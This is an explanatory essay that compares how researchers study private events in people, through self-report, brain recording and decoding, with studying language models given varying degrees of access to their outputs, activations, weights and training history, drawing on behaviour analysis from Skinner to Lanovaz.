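# Studying machine behaviour with full access to internal states

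## Private events, machine behaviour and full access

A researcher who wants to explain why a person did something can watch the behaviour and ask the person about it, but cannot observe most of what went on in the person's mind. Behaviour analysts, psychologists who explain behaviour by its surroundings and history, use the term "private events" for stimuli or responses that only the individual having them can observe, such as a silent thought or a pain. A researcher who studies a machine often has far more access. Someone who has the machine itself can open its hardware, read its code, record the numbers inside it while it runs, and change them to see what happens.

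Marc Lanovaz (2022), in *Some Characteristics and Arguments in Favor of a Science of Machine Behavior Analysis*, contrasted machines with people while arguing that behavioural researchers and engineers should work together. In the study of people, he wrote, many covert events such as silent speech and imagery remain "inaccessible and unmanipulable to the experimenter". A machine's hardware and software do not pose that problem, and he considered this a major difference between machines and living organisms. Access and manipulation are separate problems, since a psychologist who could observe a thought would still have no way to remove it and see what the person did without it.

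Full access means being able to record, copy and change a machine's code, its weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a particular input), and to consult the record of its training. Researchers disagree about how much this access helps explain behaviour. Some think the best explanations come from outside the machine, from its inputs, outputs and history. Lanovaz takes this view and would leave the internals to engineers. Others look for the explanation in the mechanism inside. A third group argues that even a complete record of the numbers is not itself an explanation.

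### Antecedent, behaviour, consequence

Behaviour analysis goes back to the psychologist B. F. Skinner. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Contingencies of Reinforcement. Chapter 1*, he writes that an account of any interaction between an organism and its environment must specify the occasion on which a response occurs, the response itself, and the reinforcing consequences. For example, a rat presses a lever when a light is on, gets food, and presses more often the next time the light comes on. The light is the antecedent, the press is the behaviour, and the food is the consequence, which counts as a reinforcer because it makes future presses more likely.

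*Machine Psychology*, a paper that applies the scheme to an artificial reasoning system, calls the same three terms discriminative stimulus, response and resultant stimulus. It also allows for a fourth, the establishing operation, which changes how well a consequence works. For example, food reinforces a hungry animal's responses but may not reinforce those of one that has just eaten.

Lanovaz applied the scheme to machines. He defined machine behaviour as any observable change in the environment that a machine produces, and he limited "machine" to fabricated devices that respond to outside events and rely on changes they have retained. In his diagram, the input, or antecedent, is a change in the surroundings that the hardware can register through a keyboard, camera, microphone, gyroscope or heat sensor. The software uses these data to determine a signal, a step he compared to the brain's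 function in an organism. The hardware turns the signal into movement, light, sound or heat, and this output is the machine behaviour. The effects of the output are the scheme's third term if the machine can register them and its later responses depend on them.

In one of Lanovaz's examples, a robot says "hello" whenever it detects a human or a rat. Humans respond by interacting with it, but rats do not. Over time, the robot comes to greet only humans. In behavioural terms, the presence of a human has become a discriminative stimulus for the greeting, and the interaction is a positive reinforcer. This description leaves out the robot's internal learning mechanism. Lanovaz regarded this as a strength because it lets researchers use the same terms for rats, people and robots without assuming that they learn in the same way.

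A researcher can therefore identify all three terms without looking inside the machine. Full access also lets the researcher observe the machine's internal states, which come between antecedent and behaviour. An internal state is any value inside a running machine that can affect what it does next. For most purposes, these values matter more than the hardware that holds them. A calculator, a smartphone and a desktop computer can all multiply the same two numbers and show the same answer, as Lanovaz observed, though their hardware has little in common.

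### The working parts of a language model

Most recent work on internal states concerns language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models complicate the software box in Lanovaz's diagram. A person wrote the instructions that determine a conventional program's output, whereas the written code of a neural network mainly sets out a pattern of multiplications and additions. The results depend on the weights, billions of numbers that an automatic training process adjusted over a very large body of text. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on neural networks' internal mechanisms, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that people specify how such models learn but not what they learn.

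A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the paper on Meta's Llama 3 models, reports an average of 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English. The model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so the values at a pronoun, for instance, can depend on a name several words earlier. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the values at each position separately.

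Both parts add their results to the running list instead of replacing it. If h(L) stands for the list at one token after layer L, then, leaving aside a normalisation step,

h(L) = h(L−1) + attention(L) + MLP(L).

This running list is the residual stream. The formula implies that the stream at any layer equals the token's initial list plus everything the attention and MLP parts have added so far, which is why Barez and colleagues consider this type of network, the transformer, unusually well suited to being broken down into parts. The values in the stream and inside the attention and MLP parts are activations, which are computed anew for every input, while the weights stay the same.

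After the last layer, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by their sum. With a vocabulary of three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. In the next step, called sampling, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities. It then appends the token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

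The draw depends on a random seed, a starting number that fixes the sequence of pseudo-random choices. Training also uses seeds, and these can affect the model's weights, whereas a sampling seed affects only a single reply. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) describes five small and five medium-sized versions of GPT-2 that a Stanford team trained on the same text, each from its own seed.

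Many current models also produce written reasoning, or chain of thought, which is text generated before the answer. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models in which the "Think" versions generate this reasoning first and the "Instruct" versions reply directly. Written reasoning consists of ordinary tokens that the program samples one at a time and feeds back in as input. Anyone can read it if the operator shows it to them, even though it may look like the machine's counterpart of silent speech.

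Skinner's three terms apply to a language model with one adjustment. The antecedent is the input text and the behaviour is the output text, but a consequence can act in two ways. A user's reply usually becomes part of the next input without changing the weights. A reward during training changes the weights, so it also changes how the model responds to unrelated inputs.

### Degrees of access

Few researchers start with full access. Lanovaz noted that the code behind services such as Facebook, Netflix and TikTok is proprietary, so outsiders know little about how those machines respond to people. Someone who queries a commercial language model over the internet is in a similar position, much like a psychologist studying a human subject. However, the model's internal states are private because a company decided to withhold them, and the company can choose to reveal some or all of them.

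At the lowest level of access, a researcher can only enter text and collect the model's outputs. Access to output probabilities also shows how likely the tokens that the program did not draw were. In the three-token example, a researcher with outputs alone could take a hundred samples to estimate that the least likely token has a probability of around 9 per cent, with a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points. A researcher with the probabilities gets the figure in one run, and avoids far more sampling when a token has a chance of one in 10,000. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that probabilities can also reveal more than the developer intended, since a skilled analyst can use them to work out architectural details such as the length of the model's internal lists.

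A model's written reasoning can help a researcher tell whether the model refused to do a task or was unable to do it, which the answer alone may leave unclear. However, the reasoning may not describe the computation that led to the answer.

Researchers can use activations and gradients to examine a network's internal computation. A gradient is the rate at which a chosen quantity, such as the logit of one token, changes when another value changes slightly. Measuring how each of 100,000 activations affects an answer by altering them one at a time would take 100,000 runs, while gradients give an estimate for all of them from a single run and one backward pass. The estimate holds only for small changes.

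With editable weights, a researcher can make lasting changes to the model by fine-tuning it (continuing its training on new examples) or setting chosen weights to zero. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the code to run them can also generate outputs, probabilities, written reasoning, activations and gradients at will, so this degree of access includes all the lesser ones.

Access to a model's weights does not include its training history. The weights are the end product of training, and a researcher cannot simply look up in them which texts were used or in what order. That requires the training data, the training code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Developers of "open-weight" models publish only the final weights. Ettinger and colleagues released everything in what they call the model flow: the training text (up to 5.9 trillion tokens in the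 main stage alone), the code, the training logs and the intermediate checkpoints. Of the systems described here, theirs comes closest to giving full access to anyone with the hardware to use it.

Writers on AI auditing classify access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but they draw the boundaries in different places. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) took the three terms from software testing and added "outside-the-box" for information about how a system was developed and how its developer uses it.

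| What the researcher can reach | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Black-box | Black-box |
| Output probabilities | Grey-box | Grey-box |
| Written reasoning | No label | Black-box |
| Activations and gradients | Grey-box for some activations, white-box for all of both | Grey-box to view activations, white-box to change them or use gradients |
| Editable weights | White-box | Grey-box for fine-tuning on custom data, white-box for fine-tuning with a custom training objective |
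| Training data, code and checkpoints | Outside-the-box for data and code | Black-box for querying checkpoints; training data on a separate scale of "model information" |

Other definitions of white-box access differ further. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines it to include the training data and every checkpoint, while its grey-box access covers logs, prompts and records of tool use but none of the model's internals, such as activations. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts the training procedure and source code as white-box but usually excludes the training data. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that an auditor had "white-box access" unless the auditor lists what was available.

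*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* offers a useful rule for ranking kinds of access: resources aside, stronger access brings its holder closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. By that rule, training data and code belong at the top. But a higher-ranked kind of access doesn't always include those below it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats grey-box access as including black-box, and white-box as including grey-box, but keeps outside-the-box access separate because a developer could hand over its training records without any weights.

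Full access includes being able to copy the model. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box access", in which an auditor can run any analysis on the model through an interface but cannot take the weights away. This would work just as well for many experiments, but the researcher still depends on the developer to keep the same model available and cannot make a private copy to alter and compare.

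### Recording, intervening and re-running

These kinds of access let a researcher do three things, and the later disputes often depend on which of them someone means.

Recording means copying values out as the machine runs. Reading a stored number does not change it, so a recorded run can proceed exactly as an unrecorded one. A record shows which values accompanied the behaviour, but cannot by itself show that any of them affected it.

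An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or internal state, made to see what changes in behaviour. Behaviour analysts have always intervened on inputs. Lanovaz sketches an experiment in which, in one phase, someone with a neutral face says a made-up word to a chatbot, and in the next, the person smiles whenever the chatbot responds within two seconds. With full access, the experimenter can instead keep the input identical and change one number inside the machine. Charnock and colleagues put viewing activations and changing them at different levels of access. Arguments should distinguish the two just as carefully, because evidence from a recording can look much like evidence from an intervention.

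Researchers can re-run a model from the same starting point. The same code, weights, input and seed should give the same output, apart from small rounding differences that parallel hardware can introduce. No one can do this with a person, because a person who is asked a question a second time has already heard it once. Re-running also helps researchers isolate the effect of an intervention. They run the model once unchanged and once with a single value changed, so they can attribute any difference in the output to that change.

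Repeating a training run takes far more computing than repeating a reply. Ettinger and colleagues report that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of their 32-billion-weight "Think" model. They used a cluster of 1,024 specialised processors and estimate the cost at roughly 2.75 million dollars. A researcher may have every file needed to retrain such a model under slightly different conditions and still be unable to afford it. The experiment with ten GPT-2 models was feasible largely because those models are small. The medium-sized ones have about a hundredth as many weights as the Think model.

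### What a complete record contains

The size of a recording is easy to work out. The smallest Llama 3 model has 32 layers, and its residual stream holds 4,096 values per token. So does the smaller Olmo 3 model, according to the architecture table in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*. Taking the stream once after each layer gives

32 × 4,096 = 131,072 values per token,

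and for a text of 1,000 tokens about 131 million. At Llama 3's average that text would run to some 3,900 characters, roughly a page and a half. If each value takes two bytes, as in the 16-bit number format that Ettinger and colleagues used for training, the record fills about 262 megabytes, which any laptop can store.

The residual stream is only part of the model's internal state. Each MLP in the small Llama model has a hidden layer of 14,336 values, which adds 459 million values across all layers over the same 1,000 tokens. Each layer also has 32 attention heads, which are attention calculations that run side by side. Each head computes a weight between every token and itself and each earlier token, which adds another 513 million values. Together with the residual stream, this makes more than 1.1 billion values for a page and a half of text. In the largest Llama 3 model, with 126 layers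 and 16,384 values per layer, the residual stream alone holds over two million values per token.

Each of these values is exact, because the researcher gets the same number the machine used, at the same precision, with no instrument to add noise. No measurement of a living brain is nearly as exact. But none of the values is labelled with its meaning. In a conventional program, the author names a variable "temperature" or "account balance", and anyone who reads the code can look up what it stands for. Position 2,071 in the residual stream after layer 17 has no name, because no person decided what to put there.

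The individual positions in the residual stream lack names, and nothing in the computation singles them out as the units that carry meaning. Barez and colleagues describe this by saying that the residual stream has no privileged basis. Suppose the stream had only two values, which for some token are (3, 4), and a later part of the network multiplies them by its weights (2, 1) and adds the results, giving 10. If we rotate both pairs through the same angle, the values become (5, 0) and the weights (2, −1), and the result is still 10. One could rotate the whole residual stream of a real model the same way, adjusting the weights of every part that connects to it, and the model would give the same outputs even though almost every recorded number would be different.

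The hidden layers of the MLPs are different because a nonlinear function acts on each value separately, so a rotation would change the outcome. Single values in those layers are therefore more likely to have their own meanings, and early researchers tried to interpret them one by one. They often found that a single value rose strongly for several concepts with no connection that a human could see.

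## How private events in people are studied

### Learning the word for a pain

Children usually learn words from people who can see what the words refer to. A parent can approve when a child says "red" in front of a red ball, and correct the child who says it in front of a blue one. Nobody can teach "toothache" in quite this way, because a parent cannot feel the child's pain.

In *The operational analysis of psychological terms*, Skinner (1945) tried to explain how people learn words for private events. He took it for granted that people respond to private stimuli, and asked how others can reinforce the right response when they have "no contact with the tooth" (reprinted in *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28*, B. F. Skinner Foundation). Researchers face a related difficulty. They would like to predict what a person will say from independent knowledge of the stimulus, but with a toothache they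 have to infer the stimulus from what the person says.

Skinner gave four answers and considered the list exhaustive.

Parents can use visible causes of pain to teach a child words for it. When a child falls and grazes a knee, they say "that hurts" and approve when the child says it too. The pain is private, but it usually accompanies the visible graze, so the child comes to use the words for the pain. The two need not always occur together, since a learned response can persist even when reinforcement is only occasional and sometimes mistaken.

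More commonly, parents infer what a child feels from a visible reaction. A child with toothache holds its jaw, grimaces and groans without being taught to, and its parents supply the word "toothache". The B. F. Skinner Foundation text notes that this inference "is not always correct". A child with earache, for example, might also hold its jaw.

Some words start out as names for visible behaviour. A child who reads aloud learns to say "I'm reading", and any adult nearby can check. Later the child reads silently, perhaps because reading aloud bothers other people, as Moore (2001) observes in *On Psychological Terms That Appeal to the Mental*. Skinner supposed that silent behaviour produces a weaker form of the same stimulation, so the child can still use the word when reading silently.

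The remaining words are metaphors. People call water agitated before they call themselves agitated, and the word carries over because the two conditions share some property. Skinner put "depressed" and "ebullient" in the same class. Moore explains "sharp" and "dull" pains similarly, saying that people learn the words from being struck by sharp and dull objects.

All four methods tie the word to something public, so the word can only be as accurate as the link between the public event and the private one. Parents cannot reward a child for responding to the private event alone. A man who says he is angry may be responding to a feeling, or to his raised voice and clenched fists, and neither he nor his listeners can be sure how much each contributes. Skinner thought this explained why people have never settled on a stable, uniform vocabulary for private events.

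Skinner gave an example of the resulting vagueness in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953; online edition, B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014). Suppose someone asks you to think of the number seven, and you report that you have. You may have pictured the numeral, the written word or seven spots, or said "seven" to yourself. People rarely need to distinguish these, so they use the same words for all of them, and a researcher learns very little from your report about what happened.

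Early in the twentieth century, structuralist psychologists claimed that a trained observer could identify as many as 42,415 different sensations. Moore doubts this, partly because no listener could have taught anyone such fine distinctions, and partly because people seem to lack the sensory nerves to detect so many events inside their own bodies, which better teaching would not change. People may also misreport what they do detect, for example by claiming to be in pain to get attention or avoid a hard job.

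### Reports about the causes of choices

Skinner called a verbal report "only half the story" because a researcher also needs independent information about what the report describes. Social psychologists got some of this information without observing anyone's internal states. They changed something that influenced people's choices, then asked the people why they had chosen as they did.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes two studies run as consumer surveys in shops. The interviewers asked 378 passers-by which of four different nightgowns was the best quality, and asked 52 others the same about four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the right-most pair of stockings to the left-most by almost four to one, and position affected the nightgown choices in the same direction. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the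 interviewers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words, then did a word-association task. Some pairs were meant to prompt particular answers. A student who had learned "ocean-moon", for instance, might be more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such prompts, the average frequency of the target answers rose from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they hardly ever gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

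About a third of the students agreed that the word pairs had probably affected them once the experimenters suggested it. To check whether these students had noticed an effect, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number who reported an influence by an estimate of the number influenced. Suppose 20 of 100 students prompted by the pairs answer "Tide", compared with 10 of 100 unprompted students. The pairs then account for about ten answers, and if 15 students say the pairs influenced them, the ratio is 150 per cent. The actual ratios for the eight words ranged from 0 to 244 per cent, so the students' agreement was a poor guide to whether the pairs had worked.

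People also reported being influenced by things that had no detectable effect. A group of 152 students read an upsetting scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some of them in a version without a description of a baby's messy crib. Removing the passage made no detectable difference to the scene's reported emotional impact, but 86 per cent of the students who had read the passage said it had increased the impact. Students who saw the passage only afterwards predicted nearly the same effect.

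Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked why they made a choice answer from a general theory about what influences such choices, not from a memory of their own thinking. If so, their reports will be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong when it is something like an item's position on a table. The best evidence for this comes from the students who guessed the effect of the Updike passage, because they had not read it in place and still gave much the same answer as those who had.

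These studies do not show how often people are wrong in everyday life, because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations in which they expected errors. They admit, though, that their own predictions were no better than their subjects' reports. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a re-examination of the stocking study, objects that sceptics have misidentified what the shoppers could have been introspecting about. The results of that study show that position influenced the group, but they cannot show which shoppers were wrong to deny its influence, since about 13 of the 52 would have picked the right-most stockings even if position had no effect.

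Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals explaining choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. Sometimes the experimenter handed over the chosen picture and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand over the other picture instead and asked the same question.

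Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time. Including swaps they claimed in a later interview to have noticed, the figure was at most 26 per cent. People with unlimited time to choose noticed swaps more often than those with two or five seconds, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference overall.

Three raters, who did not know which trials involved a swap, found the explanations about equally emotional, detailed and confident whether or not the faces had been swapped. Some participants justified their supposed choice with a feature that only the swapped-in face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde, which cannot have been the reason for their original choice. Others described the face they had really chosen, so some trace of the original decision survived. A listener could not have told the sincere and mistaken explanations apart by tone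 or detail, but this similarity does not show that the explanations of real choices were also invented.

More recent work gives a more favourable picture of people's self-knowledge. In five studies, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*) asked participants to choose between options that differ in several ways, such as homes to rent, and then to report how they thought they had chosen. The researchers compared these reports with the processes they inferred by fitting computational models to the choices. The reports' accuracy varied a lot between people, but it was often high, and higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted.

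The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because a renter's likely reasons, such as price and size, are in plain view, and Nisbett and Wilson expected accurate reports under those conditions. They would add that being right about the cause does not prove that anyone observed it, since a good theory would give the same answer. To tell observation from theory, a researcher could test whether people describe their own choices better than a well-informed stranger does. Researchers have begun to put similar questions to language models, whose internal states they can check.

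### Recording and changing the brain

Instruments let researchers study private events without relying on self-report, but Skinner did not expect them to solve the problem of privacy entirely. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation text, he argues that an internal event stays private in ordinary conversation, however clearly a laboratory exposes it. Parents still teach the word "toothache" from groans and swollen gums, because they have no instruments to detect the pain itself.

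Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, covers the whole brain without surgery. It tracks changes in blood oxygen caused by the activity of nearby neurons. These changes usually peak about five seconds after the activity, and the scanner typically averages over cubes two or three millimetres wide, each containing a very large number of neurons. A researcher can therefore see that a region became more active, but not which cells fired or in what order.

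Implanted electrodes can record a single neuron's electrical pulses even when they are only milliseconds apart. *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) reports that the densest probes now record from thousands of neurons over long periods. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so even a recording of 10,000 would include only about one in 8.6 million. Implanting electrodes also requires brain surgery, which ethics committees will not approve for healthy volunteers solely for research. Most human recordings come from patients with epilepsy, whose surgeons need to locate the source of their seizures, or from people with paralysis who join trials of implants. In the epilepsy cases, surgeons also choose where to place the electrodes based on medical need.

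Recordings of this kind led to the discovery of "concept cells". Serre and Pavlick describe neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region on the inner side of each temple, that respond selectively to the Sydney Opera House or to a particular person, such as the actor Jennifer Aniston. Because no patient can look at every possible picture, the researcher knows only that a neuron responded to Aniston and not to the other pictures in the set, which doesn't establish that the neuron stands for her.

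To find out whether brain activity affects behaviour, researchers have to change the activity. Within safety limits, they may hold a magnetic coil against a healthy volunteer's head to briefly disturb a patch of the brain's surface. Before cutting, surgeons sometimes stimulate an awake patient's brain with electrodes to find areas needed for speech. Both techniques affect many neurons at once. Researchers can be much more selective in laboratory animals, where they can add a gene that makes chosen neurons respond to light, then switch those neurons on or off with a laser.

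A lesion, or damage to part of the brain, permanently removes that part's contribution. Researchers may not damage a healthy person's brain as an experiment, so human evidence comes from strokes, injuries and operations. In 1953, a surgeon removed parts of both medial temporal lobes from Henry Molaison to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events, though he could still improve at motor skills. Psychologists learned a great deal about memory from his case, but they could not put the tissue back to check that its absence was the cause, or remove a slightly different part from the same man to compare the effects.

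### Decoding language from brain activity

A decoder is a statistical model that estimates from brain activity what a person heard, saw or silently said. Researchers choose speech to play to a participant, record the participant's brain activity, train the decoder to link the two, and test it on recordings left out of the training. Silent speech is harder to study because nobody else can hear it. Researchers usually tell participants which words to imagine, but still have to trust participants' own reports that they did so.

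The recording method limits what a decoder can recover. fMRI measures a blood response that takes about five seconds to peak, and a person speaking two or three words a second says 10 to 15 words in that time. An fMRI decoder is therefore better suited to recovering the gist of a passage than its exact words. Electrodes in the areas that control speech can follow much faster changes. Engineers developed speech implants for people with paralysis mainly by decoding attempts to speak, and researchers have also used electrode recordings to study imagined speech.

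Reported accuracies can be hard to compare. In an identification test, the decoder has to pick the right passage or video from a list. With 100 candidates, a score of 30 per cent is 30 times better than chance, though the decoder still gets most trials wrong. Other researchers report an error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the original. A ten-word sentence with two wrong words and one missing has an error rate of 30 per cent. The same rate is far more impressive if the decoder chose from a full dictionary than from a few dozen words.

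Many decoders also use a language model to turn uncertain guesses into sentences. The model assigns "tea" a high probability after "cup of", so it may add the word even when the brain recording gave little evidence for it. A researcher can check for this by feeding the system recordings from the wrong moment and measuring how much of its accuracy remains.

The same caution applies to models that predict brain activity or behaviour. Serre and Pavlick discuss a model trained on recordings from the visual cortex of mice. It predicts how neurons will respond to new kinds of images and in new animals, and it also captures information about cell types and connections. They also discuss Centaur, which predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. After it was trained on those choices, its internal states matched human fMRI recordings more closely. However, critics found that Centaur could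 sometimes predict choices well without any information about the task, by relying on patterns in the sequence of earlier choices. No person in the experiment could have decided that way. A good match with brain activity is therefore weak evidence that a model works as the brain does.

### A worm with a wiring diagram

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a useful test of whether these problems come from the size of the human brain and whether a complete map would solve them. The adult hermaphrodite has only 302 neurons. Anatomists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986, and later researchers have refined it.

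The worm's wiring diagram shows where two neurons connect, but it does not fully determine how strongly one affects the other, or whether it excites or inhibits it. Neurons also release small proteins called neuropeptides, which can spread through the worm and affect cells that the releasing neuron isn't directly connected to, so one neuron's influence on another may depend on chemicals the diagram leaves out. To measure that influence, researchers have to activate a neuron and see which others respond.

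A neural network's weights are more informative than a wiring diagram because they give the strength and sign of every connection. The code specifies everything else that happens between input and output. A researcher with the weights and the code can therefore calculate every activation for any input, but would still have to do the experiment if they had only the worm's wiring diagram.

Living neurons are also noisy. Ion channels, the tiny gates in a cell's membrane that help produce its electrical pulses, open and close partly at random. Bikić, Kaspar and Pernice (2025), in *The cost of unmodeled biological complexity in artificial neural networks*, point out that the number of channels can also change over time. They contrast this with artificial networks, where engineers add randomness on purpose and control it from outside. Researchers cannot make the randomness in a worm or a person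 repeatable by fixing a seed, as they can in an artificial network.

### People, animals and networks compared

Repeating an experiment on a person is also a problem because the person remembers earlier trials. When participants in a study by Johansson and colleagues noticed a swapped face, they became suspicious and watched for more, so the researchers had to discard all of those participants' later trials to get a fair detection rate. Laboratory animals remember earlier trials too, but a researcher can control much more of what happened to them beforehand.

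| | People | Laboratory animals | Neural networks with full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whole brain at low resolution, or a tiny share of single neurons | Thousands of single neurons; much of the nervous system in very small animals | Every weight and activation |
| Noise | High, from both the cells and the instruments | High, though invasive methods give clearer signals | None in the stored values; small rounding differences between some runs |
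| Intervention | Mild stimulation in volunteers; implants and surgery only for medical reasons or approved trials | Chosen groups of neurons, and sometimes single ones, within ethical limits | Any value, alone or in combination |
| Repetition | The person remembers and changes | The animal remembers and changes | From the same starting state as often as needed |
| Copying | Impossible; even identical twins have different brains | Genetically similar animals, but no copies of a trained brain | Exact copies |
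| Known history | Partial records and memories | Controlled housing and training, but no complete record | Complete if the developer kept the data, code and checkpoints |

Networks have the advantage in every row, but the table doesn't cover how to interpret a recorded state. A neuroscientist learns what a pattern of activity means by comparing it with what the person saw, did or reported, and a researcher studying a network's activations has to do much the same. For a private event such as pain, the neuroscientist usually has to rely on the person's own words, which are vague in the ways Skinner described. A researcher studying a network can make far more comparisons and test them by changing the activations, but still has to infer what the activations mean.

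## The view that behaviour is best explained from outside the machine

A recording of every neuron in a person's brain would not, by itself, show how the brain came to work that way. Behaviour analysts have long made similar arguments about people, and some now make them about machines. They accept that researchers can inspect a machine's internal states. In their view, those states show how the machine produces a response, but its surroundings and history explain why it gives that response and not another.

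### Inner events as links in a chain

Skinner accepted that people have thoughts and feelings, which he considered physical events inside the body. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, he writes that the skin is "not that important as a boundary". He called his position radical behaviourism to distinguish it from methodological behaviourism, which confines psychology to events that more than one person can observe. In another B. F. Skinner Foundation text, he explains that "private" does not mean "non-physical", so a radical behaviourist can discuss a toothache, though only by inference.

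Skinner denied that private events start the chain of causes that leads to behaviour. *B. F. Skinner on Private Events* (Begelman, 2013) quotes his remark that a private event is "at best no more than a link in a causal chain". If we say that a man hit someone because he felt angry, we still have to explain the anger. If the other person had insulted him, the insult would explain both the anger and the blow. In *Behaviorism at fifty* (1984), a reprint of a 1963 essay, Skinner called such feelings "mental way stations" and complained that psychologists who stop at them leave their causal accounts unfinished.

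Skinner argued in *Science and Human Behavior* that if insults reliably cause anger, and anger reliably causes blows, a researcher can predict the blow from the insult without measuring the anger. Measuring it would help if the same insult angered one man and amused another, but a behaviourist would then look for the difference in the two men's histories. Skinner added that a middle link such as anger is useless for controlling behaviour unless someone can manipulate it, which nobody could do with much precision in 1953. A researcher with full access to a machine can manipulate its internal states precisely, so this part of his argument doesn't carry over to machines.

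### Baum against Moore and Marr

Skinner's successors disagree about whether their science needs private events. Baum (2011), in *Behaviorism, Private Events, and the Molar View of Behavior*, argues that it does not. He distinguishes the function of behaviour (roughly, why it occurs) from its mechanism (how it occurs), and thinks researchers have to understand the function first. If a biologist discovers that a hormone makes canaries build nests, the biologist still needs to find out what triggers the hormone, perhaps the longer days of spring, and how natural selection produced this mechanism. Similarly, Baum says that even if brain measurements let us predict people's behaviour, we would still have to study the past and present events that led to both the brain activity and the behaviour.

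Baum thinks researchers are tempted to bring in private events when they look at too short a stretch of behaviour. In one of his examples, a man digging in his garden stops and leans on his shovel. An onlooker might suppose he is thinking about his project, though he could be resting or thinking about food. Someone who watches longer learns that he has come across a buried electric line and sees him start digging in another direction. Baum thinks the electric line explains the change, and that whatever the man said to himself was just part of dealing with it. This is the "molar" view, which seeks to explain extended activities rather than momentary responses.

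Moore (2017), in *Private Behavioral Events*, includes private events in his explanation of behaviour. He regards silent thinking as behaviour on a reduced scale that uses the same response system as public behaviour. He asks readers to think about raising one finger or two, without moving, and then to say how many they thought of. Their answer depends on something no onlooker could see. Moore still agrees with Skinner that a private event is a link in a chain, that it sometimes has no influence, and that researchers should trace it back to the environment.

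Marr (2011), in *Has Radical Behaviorism Lost Its Right to Privacy?*, objects that tracing causes further back soon stops being informative. In his example, he remembers leaving some papers in his office and goes back for them. He sees no reason to deny that the thought helped cause his return. One could ask what caused the thought, and what caused that, all the way back to the Big Bang, but each answer would be more speculative than the last. He also compares Baum's position to saying that connecting a battery to a circuit causes a magnetic field, which is true but leaves out the flow of charge and what about a battery makes the field possible.

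They also disagree about whether instruments could make thoughts public. Baum imagines an "antiprivacy machine", a helmet that displays the wearer's thoughts on a screen. He argues that if the screen shows "I shot the sheriff" and the wearer denies having thought it, nobody else can settle the matter. Marr replies that engineers could test the helmet like any other instrument. For example, they could check that it displays "Who am I?" first when the wearer says the words aloud and then when the wearer says them silently. This is a sensible test, although the engineers would have to take the wearer's word for what was said silently.

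Marr's other evidence includes monkeys that learned to operate devices through recordings from their brain cells. Their muscles were active at first, but the monkeys still controlled the devices after this activity disappeared. Baum (2011), in *No Need for Private Events in a Science of Behavior*, answers cases like this by distinguishing things that nobody has yet observed from things that nobody can observe. Neptune was in the first category until astronomers, who had predicted it from a well-developed theory, found it. Baum also puts neural activity in the first category and does not object to measuring it, but he thinks no instrument could ever make a thought or feeling public.

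By this reasoning, anything researchers can measure is not a private event, so no measurement could show Baum that his science needs private events. Dougher (2013) suspects in *Behaviorisms and Private Events* that data may never settle the dispute.

### Lanovaz's behavioural science of machines

Lanovaz would leave a machine's internal states to engineers, as behaviour analysts leave the brain to physiologists. He wants to study only the machine behaviour that affects a user and that researchers cannot predict. A keyboard that produces a "k" whenever someone presses that key, for example, is too predictable to be worth an experiment.

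Lanovaz argues that engineers often can't predict such behaviour from the code. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter, and within 24 hours it was posting racist messages and the company had to intervene. Its engineers knew the code, but not how Tay would respond to what people said to it. Lanovaz thinks that testing Tay with different inputs might have prevented the problem. He also doubts that outsiders could predict the specific responses of services such as Facebook and TikTok without experiments, even if they had the source code. This is a good argument against relying on code alone, but it is weaker against someone who also records and changes the internal states of the running machine, since those states reflect the inputs it has received.

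Lanovaz gives the example of a calculator, a smartphone and a desktop computer, which all multiply correctly. Explaining this in terms of circuits would require a separate account for each device, while a single description of inputs and outputs covers all three. But this only shows that the hardware is the wrong place to look. One program might calculate each product and another look it up in a stored table, and the two would agree until someone entered a number that wasn't in the table. A researcher who knew about the table could predict when their answers would differ.

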